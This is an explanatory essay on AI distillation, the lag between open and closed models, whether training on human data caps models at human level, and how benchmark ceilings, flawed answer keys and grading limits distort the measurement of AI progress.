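A company that wants to copy a rival's AI model can start by asking it questions, whereas Mansfield's imitators had to get hold of a rival's product and work out how to make it. *Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. Companies distil their own models to make small versions that are cheaper to run, and rivals' models to catch up.

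Distillation also allows a cleaner comparison than firms or nations do, because researchers can take two copies of the same model, train one with a teacher model and the other by trial and error, and give both the same test.

### How distillation works

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, describe one of the simplest cases. They wanted to make Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reason at length before answering. Their teacher was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and they worked in three steps:

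1. They collected 59,029 questions, more than half of them in mathematics, and recorded Gemini's reasoning and answer for each.
2. They filtered the results. They removed failed or badly formatted answers, then most of the questions that Qwen models could already solve. They chose the final 1,000 to cover 50 subjects, favouring questions on which Gemini had reasoned for longer.
3. They trained Qwen to predict each next word of Gemini's reasoning, just as it had earlier learned to predict human text.

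The third step took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, that comes to about $21.

The researchers tested the result, s1, on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics contest for strong American high school students. Qwen solved 8 problems before the training and 15 after, while Gemini solved 18. The researchers then raised s1's score to 17 by having software add the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop, which made it think for longer. Those two additional problems came from extra computing time during the exam, so they don't count as copying. With only 30 problems, a difference of one or two could also be luck.

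Only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 copied answers were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn how to reason, which it can do even from an attempt that reaches a wrong answer. The choice of questions mattered more than whether the answers were correct. Choosing 1,000 examples by simpler methods, such as at random, lowered AIME scores by around 30 percent on average, and training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the selected 1,000.

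### Why a full answer teaches more than a mark

A model that learns by trial and error may be told only whether each attempt was right or wrong. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. The other attempts are all marked wrong, with no indication of which steps failed. A model trained on a worked solution is shown all ten steps, so it can correct each one separately.

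The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of its reasoning model R1, on more than five million graded attempts at problems. The s1 model learned from only 1,000 worked answers, but it needed a teacher model that could already reason.

A student can learn even more if it is trained on the teacher's probabilities. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next word. After "She poured the tea into a", the teacher might give 60 percent to "cup", 25 percent to "mug", 10 percent to "bowl" and almost nothing to "bicycle". The finished text contains only "cup". A student trained on the text alone would need many similar sentences to learn that "mug" is a good alternative, whereas the probabilities show it immediately. Developers can see these probabilities in their own models, but a company copying a rival's model usually gets only the text.

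### How close does the student get?

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) directly compares the two ways of learning. DeepSeek trained one version of a model with 32 billion weights on R1's outputs and another by reinforcement learning, with no teacher. The version that copied R1 scored 72.6 percent on the AIME, and the other scored 47.0 percent.

The advantage isn't always that large. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports averages across several exams of 71.55 for DeepSeek's student and 58.45 for its self-taught counterpart. When the French company Mistral ran a similar comparison with a 24-billion-weight model, the student averaged 60.71 and the self-taught model 58.91. The companies used different teachers and different exams, so it's hard to say which result is more typical. DeepSeek's gap may have been larger because R1 had more to teach.

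The students also scored lower than R1 itself. Muennighoff and colleagues collected the scores in this table. MATH 500 is a set of competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond is an exam in PhD-level science.

| Model | Copied examples | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1, without extra thinking time | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
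| Qwen-based student of R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1 | – | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

Copying R1 closed about 86 percent of the gap between Qwen and R1 on the AIME, but only about 58 percent on GPQA Diamond, a science exam. These shares are approximate because DeepSeek started from a slightly different version of Qwen. GPQA Diamond probably depends more on factual knowledge, and a small model has less room to store facts. It may be easier to copy a larger model's way of reasoning than all of its factual knowledge.

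A student model may surpass its teacher. It could learn from several teachers and combine their strengths. It could also catch up through distillation and then continue with reinforcement learning, in which case the improvement beyond the teacher would come from discovery. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly recommends distillation as an effective way to improve small models, but adds that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

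### What the cost of the final run leaves out

The $21 for s1 pays for 26 minutes of training. It doesn't cover generating Gemini's answers, testing other ways to choose the questions, or the researchers' salaries. It also leaves out what Alibaba spent training Qwen and what Google spent training Gemini, and s1 could not exist without those two models.

DeepSeek's well-known estimate of $5.6 million for training V3, the model on which it built R1, has the same problem. It covers only the final training run, so it excludes earlier experiments, failed runs and staff. The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading for another reason in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory. They say it omits the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distilling American models.

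Whether to count the cost of training the teacher model depends on whose costs we want to know. A follower can leave it out because someone else has already paid it. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion to reach a new level of capability, and a follower then matches it for $50 million, saving 95 percent. Someone must still pay the full cost of reaching the next level, because there is no model at that level to copy. We can therefore use the cost of copying to judge how fast followers can catch up, but not how fast the best AI improves.

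### How far behind are the followers?

Companies rarely publish their full costs, so it's easier to measure how much time separates leaders and followers. The usual way is to compare *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, whose developers keep them private. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the release date of each open model's weights and looked for the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score.

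| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

The lag grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, when it was still the best open model. Closed developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released, which would make the true lag longer.

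These figures don't show how much anyone copied. Open models can come from companies that do a lot of their own research, and the American models in the table have both the second-shortest and the longest lags.

Other measurements mostly give similar lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of 4.4 months using METR's task-length data.

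Followers look further behind on tests they can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. Developers may have trained their models, intentionally or not, on material that resembles the public tests. If so, the shorter lags partly reflect skill at those particular tests.

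Mozilla also estimates that the length of the tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. The Nelson and Phelps equation predicts a lasting gap instead.

### How much of China's progress comes from copying?

In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through millions of requests. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and say it makes development much faster and cheaper.

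The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1 came out. GPT-5 could have contributed only to later versions.

In November 2026, Reuters reported on its review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). An American official said in the report that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models was narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

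Distillation appeals to companies that are short of computing power. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team can keep the answer to one expensive query and train on it again. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them, which produced 10,750 examples in two languages for training a Qwen model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers dependent on whoever makes the next breakthrough.

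The amount of copied text doesn't settle the dispute. A few billion tokens is tiny next to the trillions of words in a language model's ordinary training, but s1 improved a great deal after only 1,000 examples. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same Chinese model with and without the American data. The experiments at DeepSeek and Mistral are the nearest equivalent, though each company used its own model as the teacher. One found a gain of 13 points and the other less than 2, and these results are compatible with either side's account.

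### Why AI keeps getting cheaper

Distillation also lowers the price of using AI, because a small student model costs less to run than a large teacher. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents.

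Copying is only one cause of this. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* lists several others, including better hardware, more efficient ways of running models, and training that teaches models to reach an answer in fewer words.

We can roughly separate the effect of cheaper computing power from the other causes. Roodman and Bye found that the price of AI fell six times as fast as the price of computing power, which implies that computing power became about 1.5 times cheaper each year. Dividing the 13-fold yearly fall in the price of AI by 1.5 leaves a fall of between eightfold and ninefold a year from everything else.

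Competition explains part of the remainder. The price of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for a new capability, until rivals offer it too. The price can then fall a long way even if the model costs as much to run as before.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to remove both effects. They looked only at open models, which any company can offer, so nobody can charge much extra for them. They also adjusted for cheaper hardware. They attributed the remaining improvement, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

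Even this threefold gain may come largely from copying. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, argues that distillation is its main cause. As the largest models improve, the small models trained on their outputs improve too, and pass scores that used to require a large model. The essay doesn't measure how much of the gain comes from distillation, and its author reports having no experience of training language models.

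The same essay gives an example of a fall in cost with several causes. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and a newer program called nanochat can now produce a model that performs as well for $73. The essay's rough guess is that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, tuning the software to the hardware for 2.5, and better training data for 8, which multiply to the total factor of about 600.

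These figures all measure the cost of doing something AI could already do. They could keep falling quickly even if the best models stopped improving, because followers could still copy existing models and make them cheaper.

### Have followers ever taken the lead?

Open models have come close to the best closed ones without passing them. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which had tracked 324 open models by mid-2026, found that every record-setting open model trailed closed models by at least 2.2 months. *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier* (Tunguz, 2026) looked at Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and found that open models had repeatedly drawn level with closed ones but "have not materially led". The newsletter Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new tasks possible.

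Companies that began behind have taken the lead. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model in 2023, and by December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the index that Raschka used. But Anthropic trains its own large models and does its own research, so its success isn't evidence that a company can take the lead by copying alone.

Leaders also use followers' models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. A model can be useful to these developers without having the best score, especially if it is cheap and they can modify it.

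Open models' record of trailing closed ones is weak evidence about whether AI can overtake people. Closed models improve every few months, so by the time an open model copies one's abilities, a better closed model exists. The best human mathematicians and writers improve far more slowly, so an AI system that copies them would need to discover only a little on its own to surpass them.

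## Does training on human data cap a model at human level?

If copying many people can produce a system better than all of them, an AI system might pass the best human using human data alone, without discovering anything. The worked curve was based on the assumption that copying ends at the level of the best human, and raising that limit delayed the slowdown.

### The case for a cap

A perfect copy of an expert repeats the expert's mistakes, so a copy of one chess player would win exactly as often as that player. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the goal as replicating an expert's behaviour, not in general as producing better results.

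*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that copying more players doesn't by itself make a model better than the best of them. Suppose a model learns from ten players and makes each move as often as they did. In effect, it picks one of the ten at random for each move. Its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best player's. The proof assumes that each player is equally likely to supply the move in any position.

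Real copies are also imperfect. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that small errors can compound when a copy acts on its own. For example, a model might learn to steer from recordings of a careful driver. The driver never leaves the road, so the recordings contain no examples of getting back onto it.

Suppose the model has a 0.001 probability of making a mistake each second, and after a mistake it stays off the road for the rest of the drive. It spends about 5 seconds off the road on average in a 100-second drive and about 19 in a 200-second drive. The time nearly quadruples because the longer drive has more chances to make a mistake and more time left after each one. For a task of *T* steps and an error rate of *ε*, Ross and Bagnell's upper limit on the extra time off the road is *T*²*ε*, which here gives 10 and 40 seconds. A model that recovered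 within a second would average only 0.1 and 0.2 seconds off the road.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy in which the learner drives, an expert labels what it should have done in the situations it reached, and those labels become new training data. If the expert could have recovered quickly from the learner's mistakes, the total error grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. But this method needs an expert to label new situations, and a library of old text can't provide those labels.

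The computer scientist Yann LeCun raised a similar worry about language models in 2023. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), his argument is that if each word has probability *e* of being wrong, a text of *n* words is entirely correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With a 1 percent error rate, a 500-word answer would be entirely correct less than 1 percent of the time.

### How badly do errors compound?

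The penalty depends partly on how developers train the model. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied training that scores a model by how much probability it gave to the expert's actual choice, which is how language models learn to predict text. They proved that the penalty then grows only in proportion to the task's length, or not at all if the total reward at stake is fixed. This holds if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and if the model can represent the expert's behaviour and uses the same rules at every step. If the expert's choices vary, the penalty can again grow quadratically. For continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially.

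Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured the problem in language models. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 steps its chance of having made no mistakes fell below half. Its accuracy on each step also got worse as it went on. When the researchers planted errors in models' earlier answers, the models made more mistakes on later steps.

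Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering didn't. Without reasoning, DeepSeek's V3 could not complete four steps in one go, while R1 completed more than 100 and OpenAI's GPT-5 more than 2,100. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train R1, so this isn't evidence that imitation alone can overcome this weakness.

The same arithmetic makes small improvements in accuracy valuable. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps without a mistake. That is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 percent. Compounding errors can therefore keep a model that copies humans well below human level for a while, but they don't set a fixed ceiling.

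### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), so it is right 78.4 percent of the time, more often than any one adviser. A majority of fifteen would be right about 95 percent of the time. But if all the advisers learned from the same faulty textbook and made identical mistakes, the majority would be right only 70 percent of the time.

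Developers can get a similar vote from a model trained on many people by lowering its *temperature*, a setting that controls how it chooses between possible outputs. The software raises each output's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that in a chess position, 40 percent of players find the good move and 20 percent choose each of three blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the good move 40 percent of the time, as the players did. At 0.5 it plays the good move 57 percent of the time, and near zero it almost always does.

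Zhang and colleagues tested this on human games from the website Lichess, whose ratings work much like Elo. They trained three small language models on games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500, respectively. The training data contained the moves and results as text, without the rules or a picture of the board. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

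At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached about 1,500. By the Elo formula, a 500-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.95, so the 1,000 model should beat even the best players it learned from almost every time. At a temperature of 1, neither model exceeded its limit, as the proof predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't exceed its limit at any temperature.

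Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the weakest players' model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of its chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits how amateurs often lose. They play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and different players blunder in different places.

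Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its data wasn't diverse enough. In positions that came up often, the group that included players rated up to 1,500 agreed on moves more than the weaker groups did. A 1,000-rated player may be like a 1,500-rated player who makes random slips, but the gap between 1,500 and 2,000 involves more than random slips. *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, a commentary on the experiment, likewise notes that much of the variety among mediocre players is noise, so removing it helps a lot.

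The gain therefore shrank from 500 points to 200 and then to zero as the players got better. If the same thing happens among top experts, averaging will help least where the copying argument predicts a slowdown. But three models trained on amateurs' games are weak evidence, and grandmasters also make random mistakes that averaging could correct.

### Combining what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform everyone it learned from. The researchers invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could have learned them beforehand. They then trained small language models on text from simulated experts, each with knowledge of some of the facts.

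| Way of beating the experts | What the training data needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising: averaging out mistakes | Experts who make different mistakes | Over 80% correct, from 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts |
| Selection: using the right expert for each question | Experts who write more about what they know | Almost 100% correct, from many experts who each knew 1% or 10% |
| Generalization: combining facts that no expert knew together | Many examples of facts being combined | 34% correct, against 20% for simple guessing rules |

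A model trained on answers from experts who are wrong 80 percent of the time can still be good if their wrong answers are scattered, because the right answer only has to be more common than any particular wrong one.

Selection can overcome a mistake that most people make, but only if people who are better informed about a question are more likely to write about it. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* gives the example of a model that answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist. Selection backfires on subjects where the people who write the most are the least accurate, such as conspiracy theories.

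As an example of generalization, suppose one expert knows which town a singer was born in and another knows who that town's mayor is. Neither knows who the mayor of the singer's birthplace is, but a model that has learned from both could work it out. Abreu and colleagues found that their model answered more than 60 percent of such questions correctly if it first wrote down the linking fact, here the town. Small models can therefore combine people's knowledge, though not very reliably.

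Whether this counts as superhuman depends on the comparison. A model that matches a good hydrologist and a good entomologist knows more than either, but it may not know more about water than the hydrologist does. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* sets a harder test, in which a model has to beat whoever is best at each question. It argues that averaging and selection aren't enough to pass, and that the model would have to combine knowledge, make better assumptions than people do about the patterns in the data, or use knowledge that people have but can't put into words. Superintelligence requires passing something close to this harder test.

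People can often recognise good work that they couldn't produce themselves. In one experiment described in the essay, researchers trained a model on people's ratings of summaries, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70 percent of the time. According to the essay, though, the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted.

### When predicting is harder than writing

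Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that a model may need more ability to predict a text than a person needed to write it. Suppose someone writes a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. To write one line, the person picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8633, 89, 97". A model given only "8633" has to factor it to predict the rest. Factoring becomes extremely hard when the primes are very large, though multiplying them stays easy.

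Ordinary writing contains similar problems. Scientists can write the results section of a paper because they ran the experiment, but a model has to predict the results without running it. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of Tycho Brahe, a sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the position of Mars night after night without knowing the laws behind its motion. A model trained to predict his notes would do better if it worked out those laws.

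Yudkowsky concluded that predicting text is a harder task than "being an actual human". Some commenters on his post rejected that comparison because the tasks people attempt aren't limited to human ability either. They agreed that training would keep rewarding improvement beyond human level. One also pointed out that the best possible score on a training task is little guide to the score a particular system can reach.

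That last objection matters most to whether progress slows. Training may reward a model for discovering the laws of planetary motion, but records like Brahe's are probably a small part of its data, so the reward may be weak. The book's website acknowledges that language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies have failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

A model might also learn such a law without revealing it. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* compares two ways of asking about Venus. If someone asks where Venus will be on 16 June, the model may make the same mistakes a person would. If it is asked to complete "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the best prediction is where Venus will actually appear.

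Speed and memory can let a model outperform people without any new insight, as Deep Blue's speed did in chess. A language model also trains on far more text than anyone could read. Speed helps most with problems that mainly require patience, such as checking thousands of cases, and less when no known method works.

The book's website also cites AlphaGo, which learned from human games and then beat the best human players. But AlphaGo also trained by playing against itself, so its superhuman play didn't come from human data alone.

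### Mistakes and gaps that everyone shares

Advisers' mistakes are usually neither fully independent nor identical. Suppose all the advisers share the same false belief on 20 percent of questions, and on the rest each is independently right 87.5 percent of the time. Each adviser is then right 70 percent of the time overall. A majority vote of three is right 76.6 percent of the time, and adding more advisers cannot raise that above 80 percent. If all their mistakes were independent, a large enough group would get almost everything right.

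The same limit applies when a single model answers a question many times. *Beyond Exponential Decay* distinguishes errors that vary between attempts, which voting can remove, from gaps in knowledge that affect every attempt. This helps explain why voting improves a model's reasoning more than its recall of facts.

Some gaps exist because the training data stops at a certain date. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) combined forecasts from several language models on 94 questions whose answers came after all the models' training data ended. The best combinations beat every individual model, but the paper concludes that models without newer information will always face a ceiling, however well they are combined. The models also had problems besides missing news. A prediction market, where people bet on events, was 1.6 to 2.6 times as accurate as the individual models, even when the researchers used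 its forecasts from the date each model's data ended.

Training on human data still caps a model where even experts share the same mistakes and where nobody has recorded what the model would need to learn. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out "skill discovery", and Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors from chess play is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

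This remaining limit is probably further above the best human in some fields than in others. A model trained only on medical books from before 1800 could avoid one doctor's careless mistakes and combine the knowledge of many others, but it would probably still recommend bloodletting, because most doctors did. If the books also recorded outcomes for enough patients with and without the treatment, the model might learn to predict that bloodletting didn't help. Without such records, it would need new evidence, such as a trial on patients. In mathematics, new evidence could come from training on answers that a computer has checked.

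## How can a real slowdown be told from a flaw in the measurement?

Suppose doctors in 1800 had written an exam for the model trained on their books. Their answer key would have recommended bloodletting, so a model that had worked out that it didn't help would have lost marks for saying so. Modern tests have related problems, and scores can level off near expert level while models keep improving.

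### Why percentages flatten

A score can't exceed 100 percent, so gains in percentage points have to shrink eventually. The odds of a right answer, meaning the number of right answers for every wrong one, have no upper limit. They are 1 at a score of 50 percent and 19 at 95 percent. *Log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. The table shows a model whose log-odds rise by 1 every year, which multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

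| Year | Log-odds | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 3 |

The percentage scores make the same steady progress look like a sharp slowdown. If experts score about 90 percent on the exam, the slowdown will seem to happen around expert level. Below 50 percent, steady progress looks like acceleration instead.

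Measuring accuracy can also make steady progress look like a slowdown. Freedom to Tinker (2018) notes that in tasks such as recognising faces, AI's error rate tends to fall exponentially and continues past the human rate without slowing. If errors halve each year from 8 percent, accuracy rises by 4 points, then 2, then 1.

If a slowdown disappears when we switch from percentages to log-odds, it is poor evidence that AI ran out of people to copy. Log-odds may not be the right measure of skill either, since each unit may not be equally hard to gain. Elo ratings are also based on log-odds, with one unit equal to about 174 points.

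Chance also hides real gains near the top of a test's scale. On a 500-question test, scores of 95 and 97 percent are too close to tell apart reliably. In log-odds, that gap is as large as the one between 50 and 63 percent, which would be easy to detect on the same test.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 tests of language models and found that on 29 of them, the top models' scores were so close that the test could barely separate them. The paper distinguishes *saturation*, where the top scores bunch near the test's ceiling, from *stagnation*, where they bunch below it. A real slowdown would produce stagnation, but a noisy or badly designed test could too.

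Developers often stop reporting scores on a test once it is saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published scores on two older tests, MMLU and MATH-500. Published scores therefore tend to end where we would want to look for a slowdown.

### When the answer key is wrong

Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key keep the highest possible score below 100 percent. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and a model has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. The best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. Engineers found flaws in about 82 of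 them (59.4 percent) that made the problem extremely difficult or impossible to pass. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned.

Those 82 problems make up about 16 percent of the test, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84 percent. With 84 percent as the maximum, the rise from 74.9 to 80.9 percent means that models went from failing about 10 percent of the sound problems to failing about 3 percent, which is fast progress.

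But models can also pass a flawed problem if they have memorized its answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible, and that every leading model it examined had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. If the model that scored 80.9 percent had passed 31 flawed problems from memory, it would still have failed about 11 percent of the sound ones. We can't tell from the scores alone whether progress in coding had slowed.

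Experts also make mistakes when they write difficult questions. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the hard problems in FrontierMath, but Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original set (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). Models' scores jumped after the correction, but the company Digital Applied (2026) says their ranking didn't change.

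Humanity's Last Exam, another test written by experts, has similar flaws. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of its physics questions and found 16 whose official answers were wrong or physically impossible. Another question, about metal fatigue, requires assuming a number of load cycles. Engineers commonly use one million or ten million, but the answer key accepts only the result for ten million. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, cites an estimate that about 30 percent of the chemistry and biology answers are likely to be wrong.

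Errors in an answer key can even make a model score below a human expert when the model's answers are better. Suppose 10 answers in a 100-question key are wrong because of a mistake that most experts make. An expert who makes the same mistake and gets 85 of the other 90 questions right scores 95, while a model that answers all 100 questions correctly scores 90.

### When graders and question writers are the limit

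Some tests have no answer key apart from the judgement of experts. Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from images of the back of the eye. Researchers usually grade a program's diagnoses against the combined opinion of several specialists, as Johnson (2018) explains in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*. If a program spotted a sign of disease that all the specialists had missed, the researchers would count the finding as an error. They could avoid this by following the patients to see whose eyes got worse.

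An open-ended rating doesn't solve the problem if people decide who wins. When voters can't tell which of two excellent answers is better, they split about evenly, and both models get about the same rating even if one is much more capable. Chess ratings avoid this because the rules determine who wins.

Exam questions are also limited because the writer normally has to know the answer. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* avoids this limit by using 68 of Paul Erdős's problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. Epoch AI chose Lean because checking ordinary written proofs takes experts a lot of work. Someone still has to translate each problem into Lean correctly, and AI did the translation for 18 of the 68.

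GPT-6 Astra solved two of the test's open problems, or 3 percent, so the test has plenty of room to measure progress beyond human level. It is less useful for measuring progress up to that level, because every model that can't solve any of the problems scores zero.

### When a rising score hides a stall

A test can also make the opposite error, showing progress when only speed or breadth has improved. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional, MaNa, five games to none at StarCraft II, a game in which players build bases and command armies in real time. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examined how quickly each side gave commands. In the second game, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute and MaNa 270, so AlphaStar seemed to have no advantage in speed.

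MaNa's fastest bursts came early in the game and consisted mostly of switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle. Six times, AlphaStar kept up more than 500 precise actions a minute for over five seconds. Korzekwa found no professional who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 in combat, and concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed. Its victories are therefore weak evidence that it had surpassed professionals in strategy.

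Breadth can mislead in the same way. Suppose AI systems solve 10 open mathematical problems one year and 40 the next. If all 50 yield to a well-known method that nobody had found time to try, the count has quadrupled without any new insight. *About FrontierMath* describes another of Epoch AI's tests, for which it asked mathematicians to help sort open problems by significance, so that a major result counts for more than a minor one.

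### How long did AI take to cross the human range?

The research group AI Impacts has collected the dates when AI passed beginners, and later the best people, at particular tasks. The group's *The range of human intelligence* uses these dates to challenge Yudkowsky's view that the human range is narrow. It concludes that AI took "on the order of decades" to cross the range in narrow skills, though most of its examples are board games. The table shows later estimates in years, and its records end in 2020.

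| Task | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to top human level | Year AI reached top human level | Recorded progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 | 2006 | at least 14 |
| English draughts (checkers) | 4 to 10 | about 38 | 1994 | 13 |
| Go | under 19 | over 30 | 2017 | at least 3 |
| StarCraft | about 0 | about 21 | 2018 | at least 2 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | over 14 | 3 | 2015 | at least 5 |

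Retinopathy doesn't fit in the table because the first program was already just below expert level. Johnson says programs took about ten years to reach expert level, but the dates given are 1996 and 2016, which are twenty years apart.

The crossing times range from 3 years to 49, and they depend heavily on where the researchers put the two ends of the range. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses an Elo rating of 800 for a beginner and 2,882, the highest rating any person had achieved. The ends are much less certain in the other games:

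- In draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates the crossing to a match in which the program Chinook drew all six games with the world champion, who then withdrew because of illness.
- Early Go programs rarely played in tournaments, so Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, had to rely on informed guesses about when they passed beginners.
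- For StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, uses the victory over MaNa as the upper end, although MaNa had finished around 13th in that year's championship circuit.

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and a program gets five guesses at what each one shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based its beginner level on tests taken by the researchers and some friends. Five people scored between 74 and 89 percent, with a median of 81 percent. The upper end of the human range was the better of two trained annotators, who had an error rate of 5.1 percent. A program passed the median beginner in 2012 with 84.7 percent, but was still below the best of the five. If the researchers had used that person's score as the beginner level, the crossing from there to the upper end would have taken less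 than three years.

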